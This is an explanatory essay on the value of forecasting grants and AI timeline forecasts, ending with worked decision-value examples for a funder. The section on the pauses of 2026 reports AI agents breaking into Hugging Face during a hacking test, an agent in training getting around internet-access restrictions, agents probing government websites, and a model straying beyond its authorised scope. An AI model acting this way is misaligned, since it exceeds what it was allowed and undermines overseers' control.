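In spring 2026 a similar argument broke out over forecasting grants from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The movement's largest funder of forecasting was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2024 it made forecasting a separate cause area, with the goals of producing more high-quality forecasts for high-stakes decisions and ensuring that the relevant decision-makers took them into account. Accurate forecasts that nobody used would fail to meet the second goal.

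In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argues that the movement has spent close to $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. He contrasts this with campaigns that have freed hens from cages and charities that have saved lives by preventing malaria. In his view, forecasting keeps its funding because it is an enjoyable game that has become part of the movement's culture.

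Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year. He would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, which gives readers an unusual reason to believe his criticism. But he had been criticising forecasting grants for years, so he also had a position to defend.

Abramovitch's $100 million is a rough estimate. His post said that the Swift Centre had received millions of dollars. The Centre denied this and said that most of its income came from organisations that paid for its work. Abramovitch replied that he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets, and promised a correction. Another commenter estimated that perhaps $10 million a year of the movement's money for AI and the long-term future went into forecasting, and only if projects such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, were counted. A third put the grants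 from Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund at $15.9 million for 2025. Spending $100 million would take just over six years at that rate, or ten years at $10 million a year. The total is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as forecasting.

### Does the lack of public cases show that there were none?

Abramovitch's main argument is that after so much spending, the benefits should be visible. The strength of this argument depends on how likely people would be to see the benefits if they existed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that forecasting has improved important decisions. If it has, but its users are intelligence agencies and AI companies that keep their decisions secret, there might be a 70% chance that no convincing case has become public. Finding no such case should then lower your estimate only from 50% to about 41%. If the users were charities that publish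 their reasoning, the chance of finding no case might be 10%, and finding none should lower your estimate to about 9%.

The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence against confidential advice, and stronger evidence against public tournaments meant to help charities or researchers who could freely say they had used them. It is also a little early to judge some of the work. A commenter from Founders Pledge, a charity that has made forecasting grants, disagreed that enough time had passed to know whether the work had been useful.

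In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* on LessWrong, a website popular with forecasters, one commenter described how he had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. If he set the threshold before the markets reached it, this is the strongest kind of evidence that somebody is using a forecast. Another commenter pointed out that such markets may understate the danger, because people have little reason to bet on a nuclear war if their winnings would be worthless after it.

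Abramovitch found the example interesting but did not change his mind. That seems reasonable, since one venue's emergency plan can be a real use of a forecast without justifying anything like $100 million.

Others in the same discussion claimed a broader change in thinking. One credited prediction markets with making the news media more careful about probabilities since 2016, when some outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of becoming president. But another noted that two forecasting markets had also put her chances high that October, at 83% and 91%, while the statistician Nate Silver's site gave her 68% on the eve of the election. A third said that pollsters had worked on their methods after that failure, well before prediction markets became popular. The media may have become more careful, but without a comparison it is hard to credit the markets.

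Abramovitch argues that forecasting survives because people enjoy it. This fits the experiments on curiosity, but he supports it mainly with his own experience of the community. He adds that if forecasts were very useful, funders would spend most of their money on forecasters working on important questions rather than on platforms and software. That is suggestive, but a funder might also build a platform in the hope that others would pay for the questions. Even if people make forecasts because they enjoy it, somebody else may still need those forecasts.

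### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied at length in the comments on Abramovitch's post. He declared his interest, since the Institute depends on grants of the kind Abramovitch wants to stop. He also agreed with some of the criticism, and said that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. But he argued that it had informed some very important decisions, including AI companies' policies on when more capable systems need stronger safeguards, and that most of the details were confidential. (He also mentioned the influence of AI timeline forecasts on careers and companies.)

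Rosenberg's most checkable example concerns AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. In the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The results also suggested that progress on them would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says the Institute was told that its work had played a role.

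Together, the document and the user's report are reasonable evidence that the tournament contributed. They don't show what Coefficient Giving would have done without the tournament, since its staff may have noticed for themselves that AI systems were becoming too capable for the tests. Coefficient Giving had also funded forecasting research, so it had some reason to want the forecasts to be useful. A note written before the tournament, listing which results would lead Coefficient Giving to pay for new benchmarks, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

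The other public examples are weaker. Rosenberg says that senior US national security officials were interested in the Institute's research on how well AI systems can forecast, but this doesn't show that they used it. He also lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, government-related research and major newspapers, which show that the work reaches influential readers. Some of those readers may have changed their minds, and others may have been looking for a number to support what they already thought.

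The confidential examples could be much better than these, or no better, since an organisation could keep the details private whether its evidence was strong or weak. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the cases. Rosenberg said that the Institute mainly shares them with its funders, who assess their value. That is better than no scrutiny, but funders may be inclined to think that their grants have worked. An independent assessor could examine the cases in private and publish only the totals. For example, she might report that users had recorded a rule in advance for 12 of 20 decisions, and that the forecast had changed what they did in three.

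Rosenberg promised a fuller account of the Institute's impact. By early October 2026 it did not appear to have been published.

### Are think-tanks the fair comparison?

Rosenberg suggests that critics should compare the Institute with think-tanks and research organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, instead of with charities whose results are easy to count. This is fair as a point about measurement, because nobody expects a think-tank to list the lives it has saved, and a forecast that influences a law may be only one of many influences on it.

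Even if think-tanks can't show their impact either, it doesn't follow that forecasting deserves the money. A donor would then have two doubtful options and might prefer a third. Abramovitch replied that the Institute should estimate how much each improved decision was worth and how much more likely forecasting had made it. For example, if a better decision was worth $50 million and the forecast raised its chance by ten percentage points, the forecast was worth $5 million. The change in probability is the harder figure to estimate, and only the stronger methods can estimate it well.

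Forecasting organisations should find it easier than most think-tanks to collect good evidence that their work was used, even when they have to keep that evidence confidential. A forecast often comes down to one number, so a decision-maker can write down beforehand which numbers would change her mind. A think-tank's report may contain forty pages of argument, and its readers can't easily say in advance what would persuade them.

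One economist in the discussion, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating how forecasts affect the large organisations that are interested in them. She was confident that the ones known to people in the field spend over $100 billion a year in total, though she thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of $100 billion and made that spending 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. These percentages are invented, and Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large sum. The economist is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could replace at least some of the guesses with measurements.

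### Do officials read the reports?

The Swift Centre's executive director agrees with much of Abramovitch's criticism but draws a different conclusion. He used to work at the Treasury and says he has asked dozens of officials about the large forecasting reports that donors pay for. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others hadn't heard of the platforms. He also says a minister's staff often remove a bare percentage from a briefing because it looks too technical.

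The interviews were informal, and he doesn't say how he chose the officials. He also has an interest in the answer. His organisation, the Swift Centre, runs workshops and advises government teams, and he thinks donors should have spent more on such work and less on platforms and research. Still, his account matches what Samotin and colleagues heard from American officials, who had no reason to promote the Swift Centre.

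He thinks the real value of forecasting comes when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, because they then have to explain their reasoning. The Founders Pledge commenter heard something similar while investigating a grant to a think-tank. Almost everyone he spoke to saw good forecasts as a by-product of a process that led to better questions and exposed important disagreements.

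Exposing a disagreement can change a decision when the estimates favor different choices. Suppose the directors should build the plant if the chance of high demand is above 25%. If one director puts the chance at 80% and another at 40%, both want to build, and explaining the gap won't affect the vote. If their estimates are 50% and 10%, the gap is the same size but only the first director wants to build, so the discussion could be valuable. An evaluator can test this by recording everyone's estimate and preferred choice before and after they talk.

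If most of the value comes from the discussion, organisations could get it without paying for a platform, a tournament or a famous forecaster. Ten officials can write their estimates on cards and compare them in an hour. A donor should then ask how much better the decision would be with professional forecasts than with the cards.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, which sells forecasting platforms, gives a similar account. He says his companies have worked with more than 150 organisations, and that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. He has an obvious reason not to blame his software, but he had no commercial reason to admit that so many clients ignored accurate forecasts, so that part of his account is more believable. He wants donors to pay for studies of the rare organisations that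 do use forecasts, and for ways to make leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision.

### What the funder did

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and gave no reason in its notice. It continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI called Navigating Transformative AI. Abramovitch welcomed the closure in the comments on his post, so his argument can't have caused it. The closure also doesn't show that the funder agrees with him. He still expects Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

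The change could still affect which forecasts get funded. One commenter pointed out that forecasting projects will presumably now have to meet the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. A proposal to forecast AI risks would then compete with proposals to reduce them, so forecasters would have a stronger reason to say whose decision their forecast could change.

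## Which decisions AI timeline forecasts change, and which they do not

Many decisions might depend on when advanced AI will arrive, such as whether a student does a doctorate or takes a job, how quickly a donor gives money away, and whether a government pursues a law that would take years to pass. But few people are known to have written down beforehand what they would do if the date were different, so most of the evidence on whether forecasts change decisions comes from people's accounts afterward.

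### Who makes the forecasts

Most AI timeline forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual job as well as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and people with unusually good forecasting records every month. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, lets users change their predictions at any time. Heads of AI companies also give dates in interviews. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI could be five to ten years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he was suggesting around 2030 by May 2026 and has since moved to 2028 or 2029.

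The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, became well known in 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group tentatively planned to revise its forecast dates every quarter. By then, it had moved its date for one important milestone about a year and a half earlier over a three-month period. It made only small changes in August but moved its dates sharply again in November.

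| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
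| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

The forecasters disagree less than the table suggests, because they are predicting the dates of different events. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms lawyers and accountants. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that the experts' date also depends on when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

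The November revision followed a single report. METR sent four researchers to spend 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They found that the models' test scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings). Lifland and colleagues published their new dates five days later. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports a forecast of 2027.

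### Who reads them, and who pays

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, then made a video about the scenario for about $160,000, including staff time. By the end of 2025, people had viewed the video 8.9 million times and spent 1.4 million hours watching it. The charity says it has no good data on who the viewers were or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

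Nobody appears to have published the total donors spend on AI timeline forecasts. Josh Rosenberg says most of the Forecasting Research Institute's grant money has gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting. But the AI forecasts also cover subjects such as economic effects and biological risks. The AI Futures Project takes donations and, on request, runs exercises in which groups act out how AI might develop. Any private spending by investors or governments is unknown.

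In 2022 Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, guessed that people had spent at least dozens of working years on AI timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. If a working year costs $150,000, 50 years would cost $7.5 million and 2,000 would cost $300 million. This range is too wide to tell how much has been spent, let alone whether it is too much.

### Careers

People who expect AI to transform the world within three years have a reason to take the most useful job they can get now. Those who expect it to take 20 years have more reason to do a doctorate, change fields or work their way up in a government department. Rosenberg, replying to Abramovitch's attack on forecasting grants, argued that AI timelines drive a huge amount of career decision-making and noted that 80,000 Hours uses them when it advises people. This shows that forecasts reach people choosing careers, but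 not how many chose differently because of them.

A few people have described how AI timelines affected their own work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls hesitating to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress.

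The head of the 80,000 Hours video programme similarly said that the weight she puts on short timelines makes her unwilling to spend more than three months on the average video. This is a better example than most because she named the decision and roughly how the forecast changed it.

A forecast can also change a career for the worse. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in 2025 that she had seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She thinks they mistakenly treat the middle of a forecast as a deadline. If there is an even chance that AI arrives before 2029, work that would have its main effect in 2029 loses about half its expected value, and anything it achieves before AI arrives still counts. Career advisers could find out how common this is by asking people to write down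 their plans just before and just after seeing a forecast, and checking what they did a year later.

### Grants and research

Some grants are useful only if AGI arrives within a certain period. When Brundage argued in 2022 that timelines rarely matter, a commenter replied that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years could justify spending twice as much on work that would be useful only in that case. Similarly, a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is worth less than half as much to a donor who expects AGI in 20. The commenter thought a donor who wanted to support a preferred AI company might spend billions of dollars. Brundage doubted that such a grant would depend on timelines as much as it seemed to, but said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote his argument.

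This shows how a date could affect a grant, but there is little evidence that one has. Coefficient Giving's call for better benchmarks, the best public example of a forecast influencing a funder, drew on predictions about test scores and did not depend on when AGI would arrive. No major donor appears to have published a list of grants it made sooner, or refused, because of a timeline forecast.

Research agendas should be more sensitive to timeline forecasts, since some research takes a decade to become useful. Ord gives the example of AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who had been sure in 2016 that AI would transform the world by 2020 would have had no reason to help found it.

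Ord suspects that AI risk researchers are now putting too much effort into plans that assume AI will arrive very soon. He bases this partly on seeing many more appeals for such work than for slower projects, and he admits that it's hard to know everything people are working on. If he is right, forecasts may have influenced research a great deal, perhaps more than they should have. But researchers have other reasons to prefer quick projects, such as the need to publish before a grant runs out.

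### How AI companies plan for safety

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI systems would be like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Rosenberg says this forecast informs much of Anthropic's work and its advice to governments. The forecast probably does reflect how the company's leaders think. But Amodei also sets the company's strategy, so an outsider can't tell whether he based the strategy on the forecast or uses the forecast to explain a strategy he chose for other reasons.

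Brundage's experience at OpenAI suggests that dates have limited value. He and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but he says it didn't help them prepare much. They still had to examine each system once it existed, because they could not have foreseen some of its risks, as well as coordinate with other organisations and win over people who had paid no attention to the forecasts.

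A company doesn't need a date if it writes rules that depend on what it measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stands against the policy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said the pace of progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks grow.

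The company wrote this threshold before anyone knew the result, just as the purchasing manager did with the note about his supply contract. If Anthropic now tightens its safeguards, a measurement of how fast AI is progressing will have changed what it does. A forecast would still be useful for safeguards that take a long time to build. For example, a company that needs 18 months to make its data centres secure against foreign spies has to start before its models are worth stealing.

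### What set off the pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026, and the known triggers were incidents and test results. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

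None of these decisions seems to have depended on when AGI would arrive. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, so it would have had good reason to stop and investigate in the summer even if every forecaster had expected AGI in 2050. Forecasts may still have had some influence. Managers who expect much more capable systems next year are likely to take an escape more seriously, and some of the confidential cases that Rosenberg mentioned involve companies' safeguards. But the companies publicly explained their decisions by what their systems had done.

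Amodei's appeal in September for the whole industry to slow down is a less clear case. The Indian Express presents it as a response to the hacking incidents, while ETV Bharat says it was meant to give safety measures time to catch up. Someone can hold the second view without predicting a year, by comparing how fast AI and its safeguards are improving now. But they are still making a kind of forecast, because they assume the gap will keep growing unless companies act.

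### Laws and calls for a pause

A law that takes three years to pass and enforce can't control an AI system in time if the system arrives within a year. Shorter timelines therefore favour measures that companies or governments could adopt within months, while longer ones leave time for treaties, new regulators and trained inspectors. Lifland and colleagues drew this conclusion in November, arguing that if AI can take over AI research in 2027, the world urgently needs to pause or greatly slow development of the most advanced systems, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

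Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, made a similar appeal that month. According to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until researchers have made much more progress on safety and security.

The new dates made these appeals more urgent, but they don't seem to have created the wish for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project was already studying policies to slow AI development in August, when its forecasters still expected somewhat later dates. Elmore had wanted a pause for years, and she argues that it is worth demanding under almost any timeline because the case for it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become.

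Legislators who want to use a timeline forecast could change the event being forecast, like the businessman whose purchase could affect the mayoral election. Since August the AI Futures Project has made clear that its dates are for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically possible. A government deciding whether to limit the computing power available to AI companies would also need to know when AI would arrive under the limit. The project's model can now estimate the effect of such policies, which could make it more useful to a government than another revision of the main date. It isn't known whether any government has used it this way.

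There is no public evidence that a timeline forecast has decided a vote on an AI law. US states are starting to require independent audits of AI companies, but the hacking incidents alone would be enough to explain that. Some of the most powerful people involved also oppose a slowdown. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, both disagreed with Amodei's appeal. A better forecast can't change their minds if they would oppose a slowdown whatever date it gave.

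### Why better dates might add little

Brundage thought in 2022 that timeline research had already provided most of its value. In his view, people had originally made forecasts partly to guide decisions and partly to show that it was reasonable to take AGI seriously. By then, surveys of AI researchers, statements by leading scientists and several government reports had shown that AGI this century was plausible. He doubted that a slightly better survey would persuade anyone who remained unconvinced.

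He also thought most of what people should do about AI was the same whenever AGI would arrive. Companies should assess the risks of their systems, governments should start serious regulation, and both should hire competent people to do this work. He named several things that would change his mind, including historical examples of people sensibly revising their plans because of timeline research. Ord's books might count, but four years later there are still few public examples.

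But Brundage made an exception for extreme cases, such as whether AI is one year away or a hundred. In 2022 he could reasonably disregard a one-year forecast. In November 2026 serious forecasters give dates from about one year away to more than twenty, and a person choosing between campaigning for an immediate pause and training students for the 2040s needs some view about whether short or long timelines are more likely. His argument is still strong when forecasts differ only slightly. If a law will take five years to work, it hardly matters whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2028.

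Elmore argues more generally that if every small change in a forecast affects someone's plan, the plan is too fragile and they should choose another. This is sensible advice for anyone who has a sturdier plan that is nearly as good. An expert in hardware security may not have one, and would achieve less by joining a protest than by working on a five-year project that might finish too late. Her argument also deals mainly with small updates. In November, Lifland moved his estimate of when AI would be able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, which is a large change for anyone with a three-year project.

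A commenter who disagreed with Elmore accepted that people plan too much around a single year, but thought narrowing the range of dates would be very useful. The commenter also thought that many people who could take the most important actions still don't expect powerful AI within the decade. Elmore replied that timelines cause panic and tempt people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence. The commenter answered that a specific forecast could also help people who vaguely assume that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done. Neither had any measurements of how newcomers react.

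### Planning for a broad range of dates

Ord's argument starts from how broad AI timeline forecasts are. He describes a forecast Kokotajlo made before the November revision for AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. It gave a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later than that. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore a 65% chance that it would arrive at some other time. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from now.

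He therefore advises most people to plan for the whole range. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk should include more projects that need five years or longer. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He also recommends spending less time on daily news about AI, and warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events have begun.

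This advice makes a single predicted date less useful, since a person who already thinks that AI could arrive next year or in 2060 will barely change her plans when one more expert says 2035. It makes rough probabilities for each period more useful, because she needs them to decide how much effort to put into quick and slow projects. The half of cases in which Ord would change his choice depend on those probabilities. He adds that probability isn't the only thing that matters, because early work may do more good while few people are doing it.

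The November revisions test this advice, since all the AI Futures forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research within about a year. TheZvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at not far below 50%. He argues that a good plan must work if it happens then and include a fallback if it doesn't. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about AI risks think the extreme ones are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

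Recent evidence doesn't settle which forecasters to trust. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on real work than test scores suggest. He looked at how long a task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time in the company's own research, and found that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated it, especially those of forecasters with the best records on world politics. Heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. A reader who takes both findings seriously should probably give more weight to early dates than before, but has no good reason to rule out late ones.

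### Forecasts that are meant to persuade

When Hassabis moved his dates closer, he acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to encourage governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. Such a motive is usually hard to prove, but he stated it openly. The motive doesn't make his date wrong, and a credible forecast could change the decision of a minister who would act at three years but not at ten.

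Timeline forecasts may well have mattered most by persuading people. Brundage accepts that they helped make AGI a respectable subject, and he disagrees with later forecasters mainly about how much is left to gain. Mother Jones reports that some sceptics of the most alarming arguments have partly changed their minds. But METR's measurements were the most influential new evidence, so a forecast of a particular year may have added little for these readers.

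A forecaster who wants to alarm people has a reason to choose an early date, and so does a company that sells AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Readers can guard against these motives by giving more weight to forecasters who publish their full range and their past revisions.

An early date can also do harm if it passes uneventfully. Ord expects some of this harm in 2027, because many people heard of AI 2027 as a firm prediction, although it was meant to illustrate what could happen. Abramovitch similarly thinks people concerned about AI safety will look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland replied that readers had so far judged the scenario fairly, but admitted this might be because events had stayed close to it. If the dates prove too early, politicians may ignore the next warning even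 if it rests on better evidence.

### What is known about the motives

Elmore thinks people discuss timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the right answer. The experiments by Golman and colleagues make this plausible, and it could explain the many new forecasts in November. But those forecasts could also have appeared because people urgently needed to know whether their plans still made sense. Offering new forecasts to people who have just accepted a long-term job would help distinguish these explanations. Nobody appears to have done this, so the claim that curiosity drives the demand for AI timelines is a conjecture.

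There is better evidence that some AI forecasts are not meant to guide decisions. Lifland helps to run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI test results and company revenues. In the debate over Abramovitch's post, Lifland said the survey was meant to show how fast AI is advancing compared with people's expectations and to identify who predicts well, not to produce predictions that would directly help with important decisions. He also said that running it again had been a borderline choice. He estimated that he and his helpers spent about 40 to 80 hours setting up the 2026 survey, so any excess demand in this case is small.

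Brundage's account supports legitimacy as a motive, at least in the early years. He says one plausible reason for the first large investments in timeline research was to build a credible body of evidence that could persuade people AGI was not a crazy subject. The people involved wanted outsiders to accept a whole field, whereas a hospital that buys a forecast wants acceptance for itself. However, Brundage was reconstructing their reasons from memory, and he said he would have to check what they had written at the time.

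The evidence that people use forecasts to justify positions they already hold is mixed. Some people who publish short timelines also want a pause, and an early date helps their case. But they may want a pause because they believe the date. Kokotajlo later moved his median from 2027 to about 2030, which weakened the argument for acting at once. Someone who only wanted to justify his position would have had little reason to publish that change.

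Blame avoidance has the least evidence. No contract, internal message or interview has come to light in which a manager or official gives it as a reason for ordering forecasts of AGI. McCandlish says Anthropic invited METR in because people outside the leading companies otherwise find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. One could suspect that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, did so to prevent later accusations that it had hidden its systems' progress. Even that wouldn't show that anyone orders AGI forecasts to avoid blame, because METR was measuring present progress.

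## The decision value of an AI timeline forecast, worked through

Whatever explains the demand for AI timelines, a funder can work out what a forecast would be worth to her before paying for it. The following example uses an imaginary funder and invented values for her projects to show how far a forecast would have to change her mind to be worth buying.

### Choosing one project

Suppose the funder wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI and can afford one of two projects. In the fast project, a team tests existing AI systems for dangerous abilities and publishes the results within months. The slow project trains doctoral students, who will need about five years before they do useful research. The projects do the following amounts of good, in arbitrary units:

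| Project | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 60 |
| Slow | 0 | 100 |

She puts the chance of early arrival (say, before 2030) at 30%. The slow project is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average, so she should choose it over the fast one, which is worth 60. If p is the chance of early arrival, the slow project is worth 100(1 − p), which falls to 60 at her decision threshold of p = 40%.

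If she could find out for certain when AI would arrive, she would choose the fast project if it would arrive early and the slow one if it would arrive late. Her average payoff would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, so perfect information is worth 18.

Real forecasters know much less. Suppose a weak forecast would move her estimate to either 25% or 35%. She would still choose the slow project because both are below 40%, so the forecast is worth nothing.

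A strong forecast would move her to either 15% or 55%. The chance that it moves her to 55% must be 37.5%, because the possible results have to average to the 30% she started with. If she expected the forecast to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. At 55% the slow project is worth 45, so she gains 15 by switching to the fast one. The strong forecast is therefore worth 0.375 × 15, or about 5.6.

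### Splitting the budget

Most funders can support several projects at once, so a forecast could also change how they divide their money. Suppose the funder's budget does 100 units of good if she divides it perfectly, which means giving everything to fast projects if AI arrives early and nothing to them if it arrives late. Suppose also that if she gives fast projects a share s, her loss in units is 50 times the squared gap between s and the ideal share. The worst split then loses 50 units, while a split ten percentage points from the ideal loses only half a unit.

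The loss is 50(1 − s)² if AI arrives early and 50s² if it arrives late. Her expected loss is therefore:

50[p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²] = 50(s − p)² + 50p(1 − p)

She can remove the first term on the right by setting s equal to p. So with a 30% chance of early arrival, she should give 30% of her money to fast projects. The second term, 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5, is the loss she can't avoid without knowing more.

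Now suppose a forecast moves her probability from p to some new value P. She changes her split to match, and her unavoidable loss becomes 50P(1 − P). Because P equals p on average, the average reduction in her loss is:

50 × (average of P² − p²) = 50 × Var(P)

Here Var(P) is the variance of her updated probability, which is the average squared distance between it and her original probability. The weak forecast always moves her probability by 0.05, so it is worth 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125. The strong forecast has a variance of 0.0375, so it is worth 50 × 0.0375 = 1.875.

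| Forecast | Chance of early arrival afterwards | Value if she must choose one project | Value if she can split her budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% or 35% | 0 | 0.125 |
| Strong | 15% or 55% | 5.6 | 1.875 |
| Perfect | 0% or 100% | 18 | 10.5 |

The last two columns assume different payoffs, so the sizes of their numbers can't be compared. But they show that a small update, which was worthless when she had to choose one project, now has a small positive value. That value is proportional to the square of the update, so an update half as large is worth a quarter as much.

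The formula also shows why a good forecast can leave the funder less certain. If the strong forecast moves her from 30% to 55%, her unavoidable loss rises from 10.5 to about 12.4, because 55% is closer to an even chance. She is still better off for having changed her split. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. It replied that the range should narrow on average but could easily widen, especially if AI seemed further away. This supports Ord's warning against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve.

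### If effort does more good on some timelines

So far, the fast project has been worth the same whenever AI arrives, but the same work might achieve more on one timeline than on another. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true. People often argue that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to work on the problem and the risk of AI takeover will be greater.

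Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this leaves out several advantages of having more time. Money and staff can grow before the critical period. Effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Researchers would also understand the problem better, although governments and other donors would probably have taken up some of the best opportunities by then.

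Forethought also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Preventing one achieves much less than people hoped if a handful of them then seize control of the world. Two of its researchers estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes about what to value or how to share the world's resources.

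One researcher's result was 0.21 if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, and 0.27 if it does so by the end of 2035. The other researcher was far more pessimistic, with results of 0.044 and 0.068. But the ratios are similar. Preventing a takeover would be worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case by the first researcher's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by the second's.

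Suppose the funder accepts the first figure, and would reduce the risk of takeover by as much in 2035 as in 2027 for a given amount of successful work. Everything she achieves if AI arrives late is then worth 1.29 times as much. The slow project is worth 129 in that case and the fast one 77.4, while the fast one is still worth 60 if AI arrives early. Her threshold is where the projects are worth the same on average:

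60p + 77.4(1 − p) = 129(1 − p)

This raises the threshold p from 40% to 46%. The strong forecast could still make her switch, but its value falls from 5.6 to about 3.7. With a ratio of 1.54, the threshold would be 51% and the forecast would be worth about 2.

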